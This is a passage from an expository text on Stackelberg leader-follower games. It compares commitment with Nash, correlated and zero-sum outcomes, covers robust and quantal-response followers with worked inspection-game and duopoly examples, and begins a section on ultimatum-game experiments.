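| J\* with randomising | The follower knows the probability and is rational | Inspect with probability just above 1/10 | Just above 0.1 |

The leader always inspects in the first and third rows, and the costs differ only because the third row assumes a rational follower. The inspection rates in the second and fourth rows are almost the same, and the cost falls because the follower stops cheating altogether.

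The leader's security level can depend on actions that the follower would never take. In the three-by-three game, column 3 costs the follower more than column 1 in every row. If neither player randomises, the leader's security level is 4, from row 1, because row 2 could cost it 9 in column 3. Without column 3, row 2 would cost at most 3, and the security level would fall to 3. J\* is 3 in both cases. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that, in general, deleting an action that is strictly worse for the follower can change the leader's security level, but not its Nash costs or its Stackelberg cost.

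### Committing to a Nash choice

If the follower always has a single best response, J\* is no higher than the leader's cost in any Nash equilibrium. Let (x\*, y\*) be a Nash equilibrium. Then y\* is the follower's only best response to x\*, so M(x\*) = {y\*} and W(x\*) = L(x\*, y\*). The leader can therefore secure its Nash cost by committing to x\*. Since J\* is the smallest worst cost, J\* ≤ W(x\*) = L(x\*, y\*).

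In the duopoly, the leader can secure the Cournot profit of 64 by committing to the Cournot output, so its best commitment must earn at least that much, and it earns 72.

The difference between leading and simultaneous play can be much larger than this. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, study a contest in which two players divide their budgets among several battlefields, and each receives a share of a battlefield's value proportional to its spending there. The follower has a unique best response whenever the leader spends something on every battlefield. They show that the leader's payoff can be arbitrarily many times its Nash payoff, and that the player with the smaller budget has the greater incentive to lead. The follower may also do better than in simultaneous play.

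The proof does not cover Nash equilibria in which the follower randomises, because the follower must then have several best responses. In Conitzer's argument for this case, the leader commits to its Nash strategy, so every action in the follower's mixture is still a best response. At least one of these actions costs the leader no more than the average over the mixture, which is the Nash cost. If the follower picks that action, or the leader can induce it to, the leader does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium. In the inspection game, that action is complying, which costs the leader 0.1 instead of the average of 2.

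Giving the leader an extra action never raises J\*, but it can raise the leader's Nash cost. If the seller in the earlier game could offer only high quality, the customer would buy and the seller's cost would be −2. Adding the option of low quality raises the seller's Nash cost to −1, although a seller that can commit gains from having both options.

Leonardos and Melolidakis give a more extreme example, the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, except that the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less if the numbers differ. Each player wants to name one less than the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both name 2 and have a cost of −2, which is also the security level. If the leader names 100, 99 and 97 with probability 1/3 each, with slightly more weight on 100 to break a tie, the follower names 99 and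 both players have a cost of about −98⅓. Leonardos and Melolidakis consider Nash equilibrium a questionable solution for games like this, where a player gets no more than its security level in simultaneous play and much more by committing.

### Ties, and comparing whole ranges of costs

J\* can be higher than a Nash cost if the follower has more than one optimal response. Suppose the leader has one action and the follower has two. Both cost the follower 0, but one costs the leader 0 and the other costs the leader 1. Either response gives a Nash equilibrium, so the leader's Nash cost can be 0. But J\* is 1, because the follower might choose the response that costs the leader 1.

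Moving first should not hurt the leader here, since it has only one possible move. The comparison is unfair because it sets the worst outcome of leading against the best outcome of simultaneous play. Von Stengel and Zamir instead compare the full range of the leader's equilibrium costs in each game. The highest Nash cost is never below J\*, and the lowest Nash cost is never below the optimistic value, so leading is at least as good at both ends of the range.

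| Game | Leader's costs in simultaneous play | Leader's costs when it leads |
|---|---|---|
| One leader action, two tied responses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Inspection game | 2 | 0.1 |
| Inspection game with settlements | −3 to 2 | −3 to 0.1 |

The last row shows how widely the leader's cost can vary in simultaneous play with settlements. The leader inspects with probability 1/10, which makes the follower indifferent among all three actions. The leader is willing to randomise if the follower complies four times as often as it cheats, however often it settles. If the follower settles with probability s, the leader's cost is 2 − 5s, which ranges from 2 to −3. J\* is 0.1, which is higher than some of these costs but much lower than the maximum of 2.

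The optimistic Stackelberg cost is at most the leader's cost in any Nash equilibrium. The follower plays a best response in equilibrium, so the optimistic leader could have chosen the same pair, or one with no higher cost if the follower mixes.

For the upper end, suppose the follower has no duplicate actions, and delete its actions that are not inducible. The smaller game has a Nash equilibrium, as every finite game does if the players can randomise. It is also an equilibrium of the full game, because every commitment has at least one inducible best response, so the follower cannot gain by using a deleted action. Every action the follower uses in this equilibrium is an inducible best response to the leader's strategy, so it costs the leader at least J\*, the leader's lowest cost over the regions of inducible responses. The leader's expected cost in this equilibrium is therefore also at least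 J\*. In the game with settlements, the deleted action is settling, and the equilibrium that remains is the one with a cost of 2.

### Correlated equilibrium

Commitment also compares well with coordination by a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to play. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring its instruction while the other obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two draws are independent. Because the mediator can coordinate the players, some games have correlated equilibria that are better for both players than any Nash equilibrium.

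Von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Conitzer describes a short proof that uses the merged linear program from the previous section. That program minimises the leader's cost over all distributions in which the follower is willing to obey. The program for the leader's best correlated equilibrium adds the constraint that the leader must also be willing to obey, and adding a constraint cannot lower the minimum.

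The inspection game shows how much the leader's constraints can matter. Let the mediator choose these probabilities:

| | Follower complies | Follower cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader does not inspect** | a | b |
| **Leader inspects** | c | d |

The players obey if four conditions hold:

- The leader stays at home when told to: 4b ≤ a.
- The leader inspects when told to: c ≤ 4d.
- The follower complies when told to: a ≤ 9c.
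- The follower cheats when told to: 9d ≤ b.

Together they give 4b ≤ a ≤ 9c ≤ 36d ≤ 4b. The chain starts and ends with 4b, so all its terms are equal, and the only solution is a = 0.72, b = 0.18, c = 0.08 and d = 0.02. These are the Nash equilibrium probabilities, and the leader's cost is 2, so a mediator helps neither player here. A leader that commits does not need to meet the first two conditions. It can choose a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, so that the follower never cheats, and its cost is 0.1. The commitment has to be binding because, under this distribution, an inspector told to inspect would rather stay at home.

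### Strictly opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, F = −L, so the follower's best responses are exactly the responses that cost the leader most. W(x) is then the leader's highest cost over all of Y, and J\* equals the security level, whether or not the leader can randomise.

If both players can randomise, every Nash cost also equals J\*. Let (x\*, y\*) be a Nash equilibrium. Because y\* is a best response, L(x\*, y\*) = W(x\*), which is at least J\*. But a Nash cost is never above the security level, which here equals J\*, so the Nash cost must be J\*. This is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, and J\* is the value of the game.

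The leader-follower model appeared early in the theory of zero-sum games. According to Leonardos and Melolidakis, von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the value of a game through two auxiliary games. In each, one player chooses its probabilities first, and the other learns those probabilities but not the action drawn. In a zero-sum game, the order of choice makes no difference.

When the players do not randomise, the order does matter, and moving first can hurt the leader. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Suppose the leader pays the follower 1 if the sides match and receives 1 if they do not.

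| | Follower shows heads | Follower shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Leader shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A leader that commits to either side loses 1, because the follower copies it, so J\* is 1. In simultaneous play, each player shows heads half the time and the leader's average cost is 0. A leader that can commit to probabilities can also get an average cost of 0 by announcing that it will toss the coin.

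Committing to a single action can therefore be worse for the leader than the mixed Nash equilibrium, even if the follower has a unique best response to every action. The proof for unique best responses does not apply here because it assumes the leader can commit to its Nash strategy, which in matching pennies is a mixture. In the inspection game, committing to a single action lowers the leader's cost from 2 under simultaneous play to 1, because the follower's response to an inspection also suits the leader.

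The three values also coincide in some games that are not zero-sum. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove this for weakly unilaterally competitive games. In these games, a player that lowers its own cost by changing its action never lowers the other player's cost, and a change that leaves its own cost the same also leaves the other's the same. The follower's best response is therefore always the worst response for the leader, as in a zero-sum game. The inspection game is not in this class, because when the leader inspects, a follower that switches from cheating to complying lowers its own cost from 9 to 0 and the leader's from 6 to 1.

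### When a best commitment is also a Nash strategy

In the inspection game, the leader's best commitment is almost identical to its Nash strategy, but the follower behaves differently. Leonardos and Melolidakis ask when this happens in general.

As the previous section showed, if a leader's best commitment is a single action and the follower has a unique best response to it, that action is part of a Nash equilibrium. So when the follower's best response is not tied, a leader can improve on all its Nash costs only by randomising. With a tie, a single action can be the best commitment without being a Nash strategy. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example in which the leader would prefer another action against the follower's response, but switching to it would change that response.

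In a Nash equilibrium where both players use all their actions, the follower is indifferent among all its responses. If these do not all cost the leader the same, one of them costs it less than average, and in a generic game the leader can get the follower to choose that response by changing its own strategy slightly. Commitment is then strictly better for the leader than the Nash equilibrium. The exception is when the leader's Nash strategy also achieves its security level, as in matching pennies.

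In games with two actions per player, the leader's best commitment is always a Nash strategy unless one of the leader's actions is strictly dominated. The seller's game is an exception because high quality is dominated but is still part of the best commitment. As a result, the customer's cost rises from −1 in the Nash equilibrium, where it stays away, to about −0.5 when the seller leads. In a two-by-two game without ties, the follower can be worse off than in every Nash equilibrium only if the leader has a dominated action. In larger games, the leader's best commitment may not be a Nash strategy even when none of the leader's actions is dominated. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example with two leader actions and three follower actions.

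In security games, where a defender allocates guards to targets and an attacker picks one target, the defender's best commitments and Nash strategies coincide more often. Conitzer reports that Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011 that every best commitment for the defender is also a Nash strategy, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a condition under which commitment gives the leader no advantage. The paper assumes that the follower has finitely many actions and breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader's cost changes continuously with its commitment around the best one, then some best commitment is also the leader's best reply to what the follower does, so the leader could have the same cost in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

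To see why, suppose the leader could lower its cost by moving away from its best commitment if the follower's response stayed fixed. The follower must then switch responses when the leader moves, or the commitment would not have been the best. If the leader's cost does not jump at the switch, the old and new responses give it the same cost at the best commitment, and the follower can mix them so that the leader no longer wants to move. In matching pennies, a leader that shows heads with probability p has a cost of |2p − 1|, which has no jump, so commitment gives the leader no advantage. In the inspection game, the cost jumps by 9.5 at an inspection rate of 1/10.

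The condition that the follower has finitely many actions is essential. In the duopoly, the leader's cost is a smooth function of its output, yet the leader earns 72 by leading and 64 in simultaneous play, because it exploits the follower's ability to adjust its output gradually.

### Two or more followers

A leader's commitment can help several followers coordinate against the leader. Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses, A or B, and two thieves who cannot communicate each choose a warehouse. A robbery needs both thieves. If both choose the unguarded warehouse, each thief has a cost of −1 and the guard has a cost of 4. Otherwise everyone's cost is 0.

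In simultaneous play, the guard's cost is at most 1 in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the thieves go to A with probabilities y and z. Then both go to A with probability yz, and both go to B with probability (1 − y)(1 − z). The guard watches the warehouse where they are more likely to meet, so its cost is 4 times the smaller of these two probabilities. Their product is y(1 − y) times z(1 − z), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4.

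If the guard commits first, it does best to watch each warehouse half the time. The thieves may then both go to A. Neither gains by going to B alone, so this is an equilibrium between them, and the guard's average cost is 2. Any other commitment is worse. If the guard watches A only 40% of the time, for example, both thieves learn from the announcement to meet at A, and the cost rises to 2.4. J\* is therefore 2, twice the highest cost in simultaneous play.

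In simultaneous play, the thieves would not both keep going to A, because the guard would go there too. A guard that has committed cannot react, and a small change in its probabilities would not move the thieves out of this equilibrium, because each strictly prefers to be where the other is. Even with many followers, an optimistic leader never does worse than in simultaneous play, because if it commits to its Nash strategy, the followers' Nash strategies are still an equilibrium among them. But the leader cannot make them choose that equilibrium.

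The equivalence for zero-sum games can also fail with more than two players. Tanaka (2019), in *Analysis of dynamic symmetric three-players zero-sum game*, considers three firms that each maximize their profit relative to the average profit of the other two, which makes the game zero-sum. Having one firm lead gives the same outputs as simultaneous play if all three have identical costs, but different outputs if even one firm's costs differ from the others'.

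### When following is better than leading

Comparing J\* with the simultaneous-play cost and the security level evaluates leading against other ways of playing the same role. A player may still do better by following than by leading, even when there is a single follower with a unique best response. The standard example is competition between firms that set prices.

van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, study two firms that sell similar but not identical products. To take a case with round numbers, let each firm produce at no cost and sell 84 − p + q/2 units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. A firm's best response to q is then 42 + q/4.

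| | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous play** | 56 | 56 | 3136 | 3136 |
| **First firm leads** | 60 | 57 | 3150 | 3249 |

The leader raises its price above 56 because it knows the follower will then raise its own. The leader earns 14 more than in simultaneous play, as the result for unique best responses requires, but the follower gains 113. If the follower matched the leader's price of 60, both would earn 3240, but the follower earns more by charging 57 and taking some of the leader's customers.

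In the duopoly with quantities, the follower earns 36, compared with 64 in simultaneous play. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that in a symmetric duopoly with a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. The result assumes that a firm's profit, when it plays its best response, either always rises or always falls as its rival's choice increases.

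If both firms would rather follow, each has a reason to wait for the other. Van Damme and Hurkens model this with two periods. Each firm sets its price in one of them, and a firm that waits sees any price its rival set in the first. Either firm can lead in equilibrium, so van Damme and Hurkens apply risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is less risky for players who are unsure which one to expect. The firm with lower production costs then leads because waiting is riskier for it, and the high-cost firm gains more from following. Van Damme and Hurkens's earlier work found that the low-cost firm also leads when firms set quantities, although both firms want to lead in that case.

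Control theorists noticed early that the value of leading depends on the game. Basar (1973), in *On the relative leadership property of Stackelberg strategies*, analysed a differential game, in which two players influence a quantity that changes continuously over time. He found three types of solution, depending on the game's parameters. A player that can choose its role therefore has to compare its cost as leader, J\*, with its cost as follower.

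## Followers who choose slightly worse than their best response

The Stackelberg cost J\* assumes that the follower minimises its own cost exactly. In the duopoly, even a small deviation from the best response can be expensive for the leader. If the leader produces 12 units, the follower's best response is 6. If the follower produces 8 instead, the margin falls from 6 to 4. The follower's profit then falls by a ninth, from 36 to 32, while the leader's falls by a third, from 72 to 48.

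The follower's profit is flat near its peak, but the leader's profit falls steadily as the follower produces more. If the follower produces e units more than its best response of 6, the margin is 6 − e. The follower earns (6 + e)(6 − e) = 36 − e², while the leader earns 12(6 − e) = 72 − 12e.

| Follower's output | Follower's profit | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 96 |
| 6 | 36 | 72 |
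| 6.5 | 35.75 | 66 |
| 7 | 35 | 60 |
| 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 9 | 27 | 36 |

As the first row shows, the leader gains if the follower produces less than its best response. If the follower is equally likely to produce 4 or 8, the leader still earns 72 on average, but it cannot count on this.

A follower that may lose up to δ in profit can produce up to √δ units more than its best response. A leader that produces x therefore earns at least x((24 − x)/2 − √δ), which is highest at x = 12 − √δ. For δ = 4, the leader should produce 10 units, which guarantees a profit of 50. Staying at 12 guarantees only 48, which is 24 less than the leader earns there when the follower plays its exact best response.

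### The worst case within a tolerance

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study this kind of caution in finite games where the leader can commit to probabilities. They choose a tolerance δ > 0 and let the follower take any action that costs it less than δ more than its best response. The set of these near-best responses to x is

M(x, δ) = {y in Y : F(x, y) < F(x, z) + δ for every z in Y}

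The leader judges each commitment by its highest cost over the follower's near-best responses and picks the commitment that minimizes this cost. The minimum, J(δ), is the robust counterpart of J\*. A commitment that achieves it, together with the near-best response that costs the leader most, is a robust Stackelberg equilibrium.

The definition does not depend on why the follower's choice is worse than its best response. The follower may have miscalculated or misread the commitment, or the leader may have estimated the follower's costs wrongly. If each of the leader's estimates is off by at most e, the estimated cost of the follower's true best response is at most 2e above the lowest estimated cost.

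The strict inequality in the definition matters in the inspection game with probabilities, where cheating costs the follower 10x − 1 and complying costs 0. When x is above 1/10, cheating is still a near-best response if 10x − 1 < δ, that is, if x < (1 + δ)/10. At x = (1 + δ)/10, cheating costs the follower exactly δ more than complying, so it is not a near-best response, and the leader secures a cost of (1 + δ)/10. If the definition allowed a difference of exactly δ, the leader would have to inspect slightly more often, and there would be no smallest probability that works.

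With the strict inequality, a robust equilibrium exists in every finite game. To prove this, Gan and colleagues consider every set of actions that could be the near-best set and, for each set, every choice of the member that is best for the follower and the member that costs the leader most. Each case gives the leader a linear program, except that some constraints are strict. They replace the strict constraints with non-strict ones so that a minimum exists. The set may then include an action that costs the follower exactly δ more than its best response and so does not belong in it. Removing that action cannot raise the leader's highest cost over the set, so the commitment costs the leader at most the program's minimum.

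James Pita and others published an earlier program in 2010 that used non-strict inequalities for both the near-best responses and the other responses. Gan and colleagues point out that the follower in this program effectively breaks ties against the leader inside the tolerance but in the leader's favour at its edge.

### How quickly the guarantee worsens

Every best response is also a near-best response, and raising δ can only add actions to the set of near-best responses. J(δ) therefore never falls as δ rises, and it always lies between J\* and the security level. Once δ exceeds every difference between the follower's costs, all actions are near-best and J(δ) equals the security level.

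J(δ) approaches J\* as δ shrinks to zero. For any commitment x, each action outside M(x) gives the follower a higher cost than its best response by some positive amount. If δ is smaller than all these amounts, M(x, δ) equals M(x). With x, the leader can therefore secure the same cost against a follower that errs by a small enough amount as against an exact one.

How small the errors have to be depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer each action to the others. The inducibility gap Δ is the largest number such that, for every follower action j, the leader has a commitment against which j costs the follower at least Δ less than any other action. In the inspection game, the leader can make complying better than cheating by at most 9, by always inspecting, and cheating better than complying by at most 1, by never inspecting. The gap is the smaller of the two, so Δ = 1.

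Lin and Chen (2024) show in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that the gap is positive if the follower has no weakly dominated action, meaning an action for which some mixture of the others is always at least as good. The inspection game with settlements has a gap of zero. It fails the condition because settling always gives the follower the same payoff as complying half the time and cheating half the time.

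Suppose that the leader's costs all lie between 0 and 1. Gan and colleagues prove that if δ is less than Δ, then

J(δ) ≤ J\* + δ/Δ

The proof mixes two commitments, much as a leader does when it tips an indifferent follower. Let x\* be the best commitment in the optimistic version and let j be the response it relies on. Since the gap is positive, the leader's cost there is J\*. Let z be a commitment against which j costs the follower at least Δ less than any other action. The leader plays

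(1 − δ/Δ)x\* + (δ/Δ)z

Action j is at least as good for the follower as any other action under x\* and better by at least Δ under z, so under the mixture it is better by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ. Every other action is therefore outside the near-best set, and the follower must choose j. Since the leader's cost under z is at most 1, its cost under the mixture is at most (1 − δ/Δ)J\* + δ/Δ, which is no more than J\* + δ/Δ.

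In the inspection game, x\* is to inspect with probability 1/10 and z is to inspect every time. Since z makes complying better by 9, the leader can give it a weight of δ/9 instead of δ/Δ. It then inspects with probability

(1 − δ/9)/10 + δ/9 = (1 + δ)/10

This is the best possible choice for any δ up to 9, so the secured cost rises by only δ/10. The leader's costs in this game range from 0 to 10, so the general bound allows a rise of 10δ, which is 100 times larger. Part of the excess comes from using the gap of 1 instead of the gap of 9 that applies to complying, and the rest from assuming that z costs the leader 10 when it costs only 1.

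| Tolerance δ | Inspection probability | Cost the leader secures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 9 | 1 | 6 |

When δ is above 9, the follower may cheat even if it is certain to be caught, and the secured cost jumps from 1 to the security level of 6. Gan and colleagues prove that no such jumps happen while δ is below the gap, so a leader that slightly misjudges a small tolerance loses only a little. Above the gap there may be many jumps. In one of their examples, with five actions per player, the secured cost rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as δ passes one, two, three and four times the gap.

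In the three-by-three game with δ up to 1.4, the leader should play row 3 with probability (1 + δ)/4 and row 1 otherwise. Column 2 then costs the follower exactly δ more than column 1, and the leader secures a cost of 1.25(1 + δ). This cost reaches 3 at δ = 1.4, and the leader can also secure 3 by playing row 2. Row 2 remains the best choice up to δ = 5, although the follower may respond with either column 1 or column 2. Above 5, column 3 is also a near-best response to row 2 and would cost the leader 9. The leader can then guarantee only its security level of about 3.86, by playing row 1 with probability 6/7 and row 2 with probability 1/7.

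Column 3 therefore matters against a careless follower, even though it is never a best response. This is why Gan and colleagues warn against removing such actions before looking for a robust commitment.

### Followers that are near-best only on average

In these results the follower picks a single near-best action. Lin and Chen also consider a follower that randomises, with an average cost within δ of the best. Such a follower can do the leader much more harm, because it can take an action that is clearly bad for itself as long as it does so rarely.

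In the inspection game, suppose the leader inspects with probability x above 1/10. If the follower cheats with probability q, its average cost is q(10x − 1), so it can cheat with probability up to δ/(10x − 1). The leader's average cost is x + q(10 − 5x). The leader has to balance less cheating against more frequent inspections when choosing x.

| Tolerance δ | Cost secured if the follower picks one action | Cost secured if it may randomise |
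|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.950 |

For small δ, the leader's loss against the randomising follower is about 2√(0.95δ), so making the tolerance a hundred times smaller makes the loss only ten times smaller. Lin and Chen prove that the loss is at most of order √δ in every game with a positive gap. They also give an example, from their wider class of problems, where the loss is of that order. With probability about √δ, the follower in that example takes an action that is worse by about √δ, so it loses only about δ on average.

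Lin and Chen show that a follower playing a near-best response can lower the leader's cost by an amount of order δ at most, which is less than such a follower can raise it. In the inspection game with δ = 0.01, the leader's lowest possible cost is 0.099, which it would get if the follower complied at an inspection rate just too low to deter cheating.

Similar results hold for Bayesian persuasion, in which the leader, called the sender, commits to a rule for choosing a message in each state of the world instead of committing to an action. The follower, called the receiver, sees the message and acts. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that the sender can do far worse when the receiver's responses are near-best than when they are exactly best. The sender can avoid most of this loss if, for each of the receiver's actions, there is a state in which that action alone is best.

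### Why the standard commitments are not enough

A leader cannot always avoid solving a new problem by using its ordinary Stackelberg commitment or its security strategy. Gan and colleagues construct a game, with all costs between 0 and 1, where both fall at least 1/4 short of the robust guarantee. These are the game's costs, with the leader's first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
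| **Row 1** | 0, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 3/4, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/2 |

An optimistic leader plays row 1 and hopes for column 1, but column 2 is equally good for the follower and costs the leader 3/4. The security strategy, row 3, also costs 3/4. Row 2 guarantees a cost of 1/2 for any δ up to 1/2.

This example counts only against the optimistic commitment. The follower is always indifferent between columns 1 and 2, so a pessimistic leader already plays row 2, and J\* is also 1/2. The inspection game counts against the pessimistic commitment too. A pessimistic leader may commit to inspecting with probability 0.11, which secures a cost of 0.11 against an exact follower. But a follower with tolerance 0.2 may cheat, and the leader's cost is then 9.56, whereas inspecting every time costs 1. The robust commitment, inspecting with probability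 0.12, secures a cost of 0.12. The instability theorem of Bulinski and colleagues suggests that many games are like this one.

Robust commitments are much harder to compute than ordinary ones. When the follower has ten actions, an ordinary commitment takes ten linear programs, while checking every possible near-best set, as in the existence proof, takes 28,160. With thirty actions, checking every set takes about 250 billion.

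Gan and colleagues prove that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, even for finding a commitment whose guarantee is within 1/(2n) of the best, where n is the number of follower actions. They start from a puzzle that is known to be hard: given 3k elements and a list of sets with three elements each, decide whether k of the sets together contain every element exactly once. They turn the puzzle into a game where the leader picks sets at random and the follower has three kinds of response:

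- A safe response, which always costs the leader 1 − 1/k.
- One response for each element, which costs the leader 1. It is near-best unless the leader covers that element with a probability of almost 1/k.
- One response for each set, which costs the leader 1 minus the probability of that set. It becomes near-best as soon as the leader uses the set with more than a tiny probability.

To keep its cost down to 1 − 1/k, the leader must cover every element and use each set either almost never or with probability at least 1/k, which it can do only by picking k sets that solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the leader cannot guarantee a cost below about 1 − 1/(2k). A method accurate enough to tell these two costs apart would therefore solve the puzzle.

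They also give an approximation method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, since for a game with ten actions per player and an accuracy of 0.1, its list of candidate mixtures has about 140 trillion entries. When the gap is larger than δ, the leader can use the mixture from the proof above, which is easy to compute and comes within δ/Δ of the best guarantee. The hard cases are therefore those with a small gap and a large tolerance. The paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time method exists for each fixed accuracy. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) shows that the general persuasion problem likewise has no fast exact method unless P = NP, but that fast exact methods exist when there are few states or few actions.

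### Quantal response

The robust approach assumes that the follower may choose any response within the tolerance and no other. Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, instead lets the follower choose any action, with worse actions less likely. In the usual logit form, the follower takes action y with probability proportional to exp(−λF(x, y)), where λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly its costs affect its choice. If λ is 0, it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, its choice approaches a best response. The formula describes a follower that perceives each cost with a random error from a particular distribution and picks the action with the lowest perceived cost.

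Doubling all the follower's costs, which changes nothing for an exact follower, has the same effect here as doubling λ.

In the inspection game, the follower cheats with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(10x − 1))). Suppose λ = 1 and the leader inspects with probability 0.11. Cheating costs the follower only 0.1 more than complying, so it cheats with probability 0.475. The leader's average cost is then about 4.6, compared with 0.11 if the follower always complied, while the follower's average cost rises by less than 0.05.

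The leader does better by inspecting about 53% of the time. Cheating then costs the follower 4.3 more than complying, so it cheats only 1.3% of the time, and the leader's average cost is about 0.63.

| λ | Leader's cost if it inspects with probability 0.11 | Best inspection probability | Leader's cost at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.84 | 1 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.72 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
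| 10 | 2.65 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.110 |

Overestimating λ raises the leader's average cost much more here than underestimating it. A leader that plans for λ = 10 and faces λ = 1 has an average cost of about 3.2 instead of 0.63. One that plans for λ = 1 and faces λ = 10 has an average cost of 0.53 instead of 0.18. A leader that is unsure of λ should therefore inspect more often than would be optimal if its best estimate were correct.

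Lin and Chen show that a logit follower is always near-best on average, within a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as λ grows. With two actions, its average loss is at most about 0.28/λ. The worst-case guarantee for randomising followers therefore also covers the logit follower, but it is more cautious than necessary if the logit formula is right.

A leader facing a logit follower doesn't need to assume how the follower breaks ties. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Best Response* that the follower's probabilities change smoothly with the commitment, so the leader's average cost has a minimum. When several actions tie, the follower picks each with equal probability, however large λ is. If the leader inspects with probability exactly 1/10, even an almost perfectly rational logit follower cheats half the time, and the leader's cost is 4.85.

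Rahman and colleagues also prove that the leader's best average cost approaches the optimistic value as λ grows, provided that commitments with a unique best response can come arbitrarily close to that value. The game with settlements doesn't meet this condition, and its limit differs from both of the usual values, the optimistic value of −3 and J\* of 0.1. For any large λ, the leader can inspect just over one time in ten, so that the follower complies about 85% of the time, settles 13% and cheats 2%. The leader's average cost is then about −0.11.

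Tipping can also fail when the follower minimises its cost correctly but dislikes risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* gives an example where the response the leader wants is an even mixture of two actions. At every nearby commitment where the follower has a unique best response, that response is to play one of the two actions with certainty, so the leader cannot induce a response close to the mixture by adjusting its own probabilities.

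A careless follower can be better or worse for the leader than a careful one, depending on the game. An inspector always prefers a careful follower, because a careless one sometimes cheats when inspections would deter a careful one. Rahman and colleagues study a defender that hides decoys in a computer network and an attacker that chooses a target. In one of their networks, the defender's cost is 47.3 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1), 51.2 against a moderately rational one (λ = 0.5) and 48.9 against a fully rational one. The nearly random attacker does the least harm because it wastes many of its attacks.

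They also compare the best commitment against a logit attacker with the optimistic Stackelberg commitment. Ties are common in their larger networks because these contain several copies of the same server. In one version, the optimistic commitment leaves nine targets tied for the attacker, with costs to the defender ranging from 63.1 to 91.7. The defender expects a cost of 63.1 but incurs about 80, because the attacker spreads its attacks over the tied targets.

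The logit commitment had a lower cost than the optimistic commitment in all 144 simulated combinations of assumed λ, true λ and network. The difference was less than 1% of the cost in one network, but ranged from 46% to 175% in a separate test of 25 variations of the game. Another test on one network used 18 types of attacker, including several that do not follow the logit formula. The logit commitment did better against 12, practically the same against 2 and slightly worse against 4, all of which concentrate on the target they consider best. The comparison somewhat favors the logit commitment, because the optimistic commitment puts the follower at an exact tie. A pessimistic or robust commitment would be harder to beat.

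Computing the best commitment against a logit follower is also difficult in general, because the leader's cost can have several local minima. *Responding to Promises* (2024) reports that no polynomial-time method is known, even for a single follower. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the players make several moves with hidden information, even if the game is zero-sum. Small games are manageable in practice. Rahman and colleagues started a standard search from 50 random commitments on a network with 16 targets. The search took less than a second, and nearly all of the runs reached practically the same cost.

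## How people behave in the follower's role

People in the follower's role depart from their best response by mistake, but also on purpose, sometimes giving up money to leave the leader worse off. The robust and quantal models treat these departures as errors. Economists and computer scientists have measured both kinds of departure in experiments played for real money. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so the usual test is whether the follower takes the action that earns the most.

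### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two strangers divide a sum of money. The leader offers the follower a share s. If the follower accepts, they divide the sum as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing. With the sum set to 1, the costs are:

- Accept: L = −(1 − s), F = −s
- Refuse: L = 0, F = 0

A follower who cares only about money accepts every positive offer and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting when s = 0. If the sum is $10 and the smallest unit is a cent, a pessimistic leader therefore offers one cent, and J\* is −9.99. An optimistic leader offers nothing and expects a cost of −10.

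The game is a clean test of whether the follower minimises its cost in money, because the follower sees the offer, the experimenter enforces it, and comparing a positive amount with nothing takes no calculation.

Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Leaders offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and one follower refused 1.20 marks out of 4. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined this experiment with later ones, giving 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, leaders offered 40.4% and followers refused 16.2% of offers. Refusal rates varied much more between experiments than offers did.

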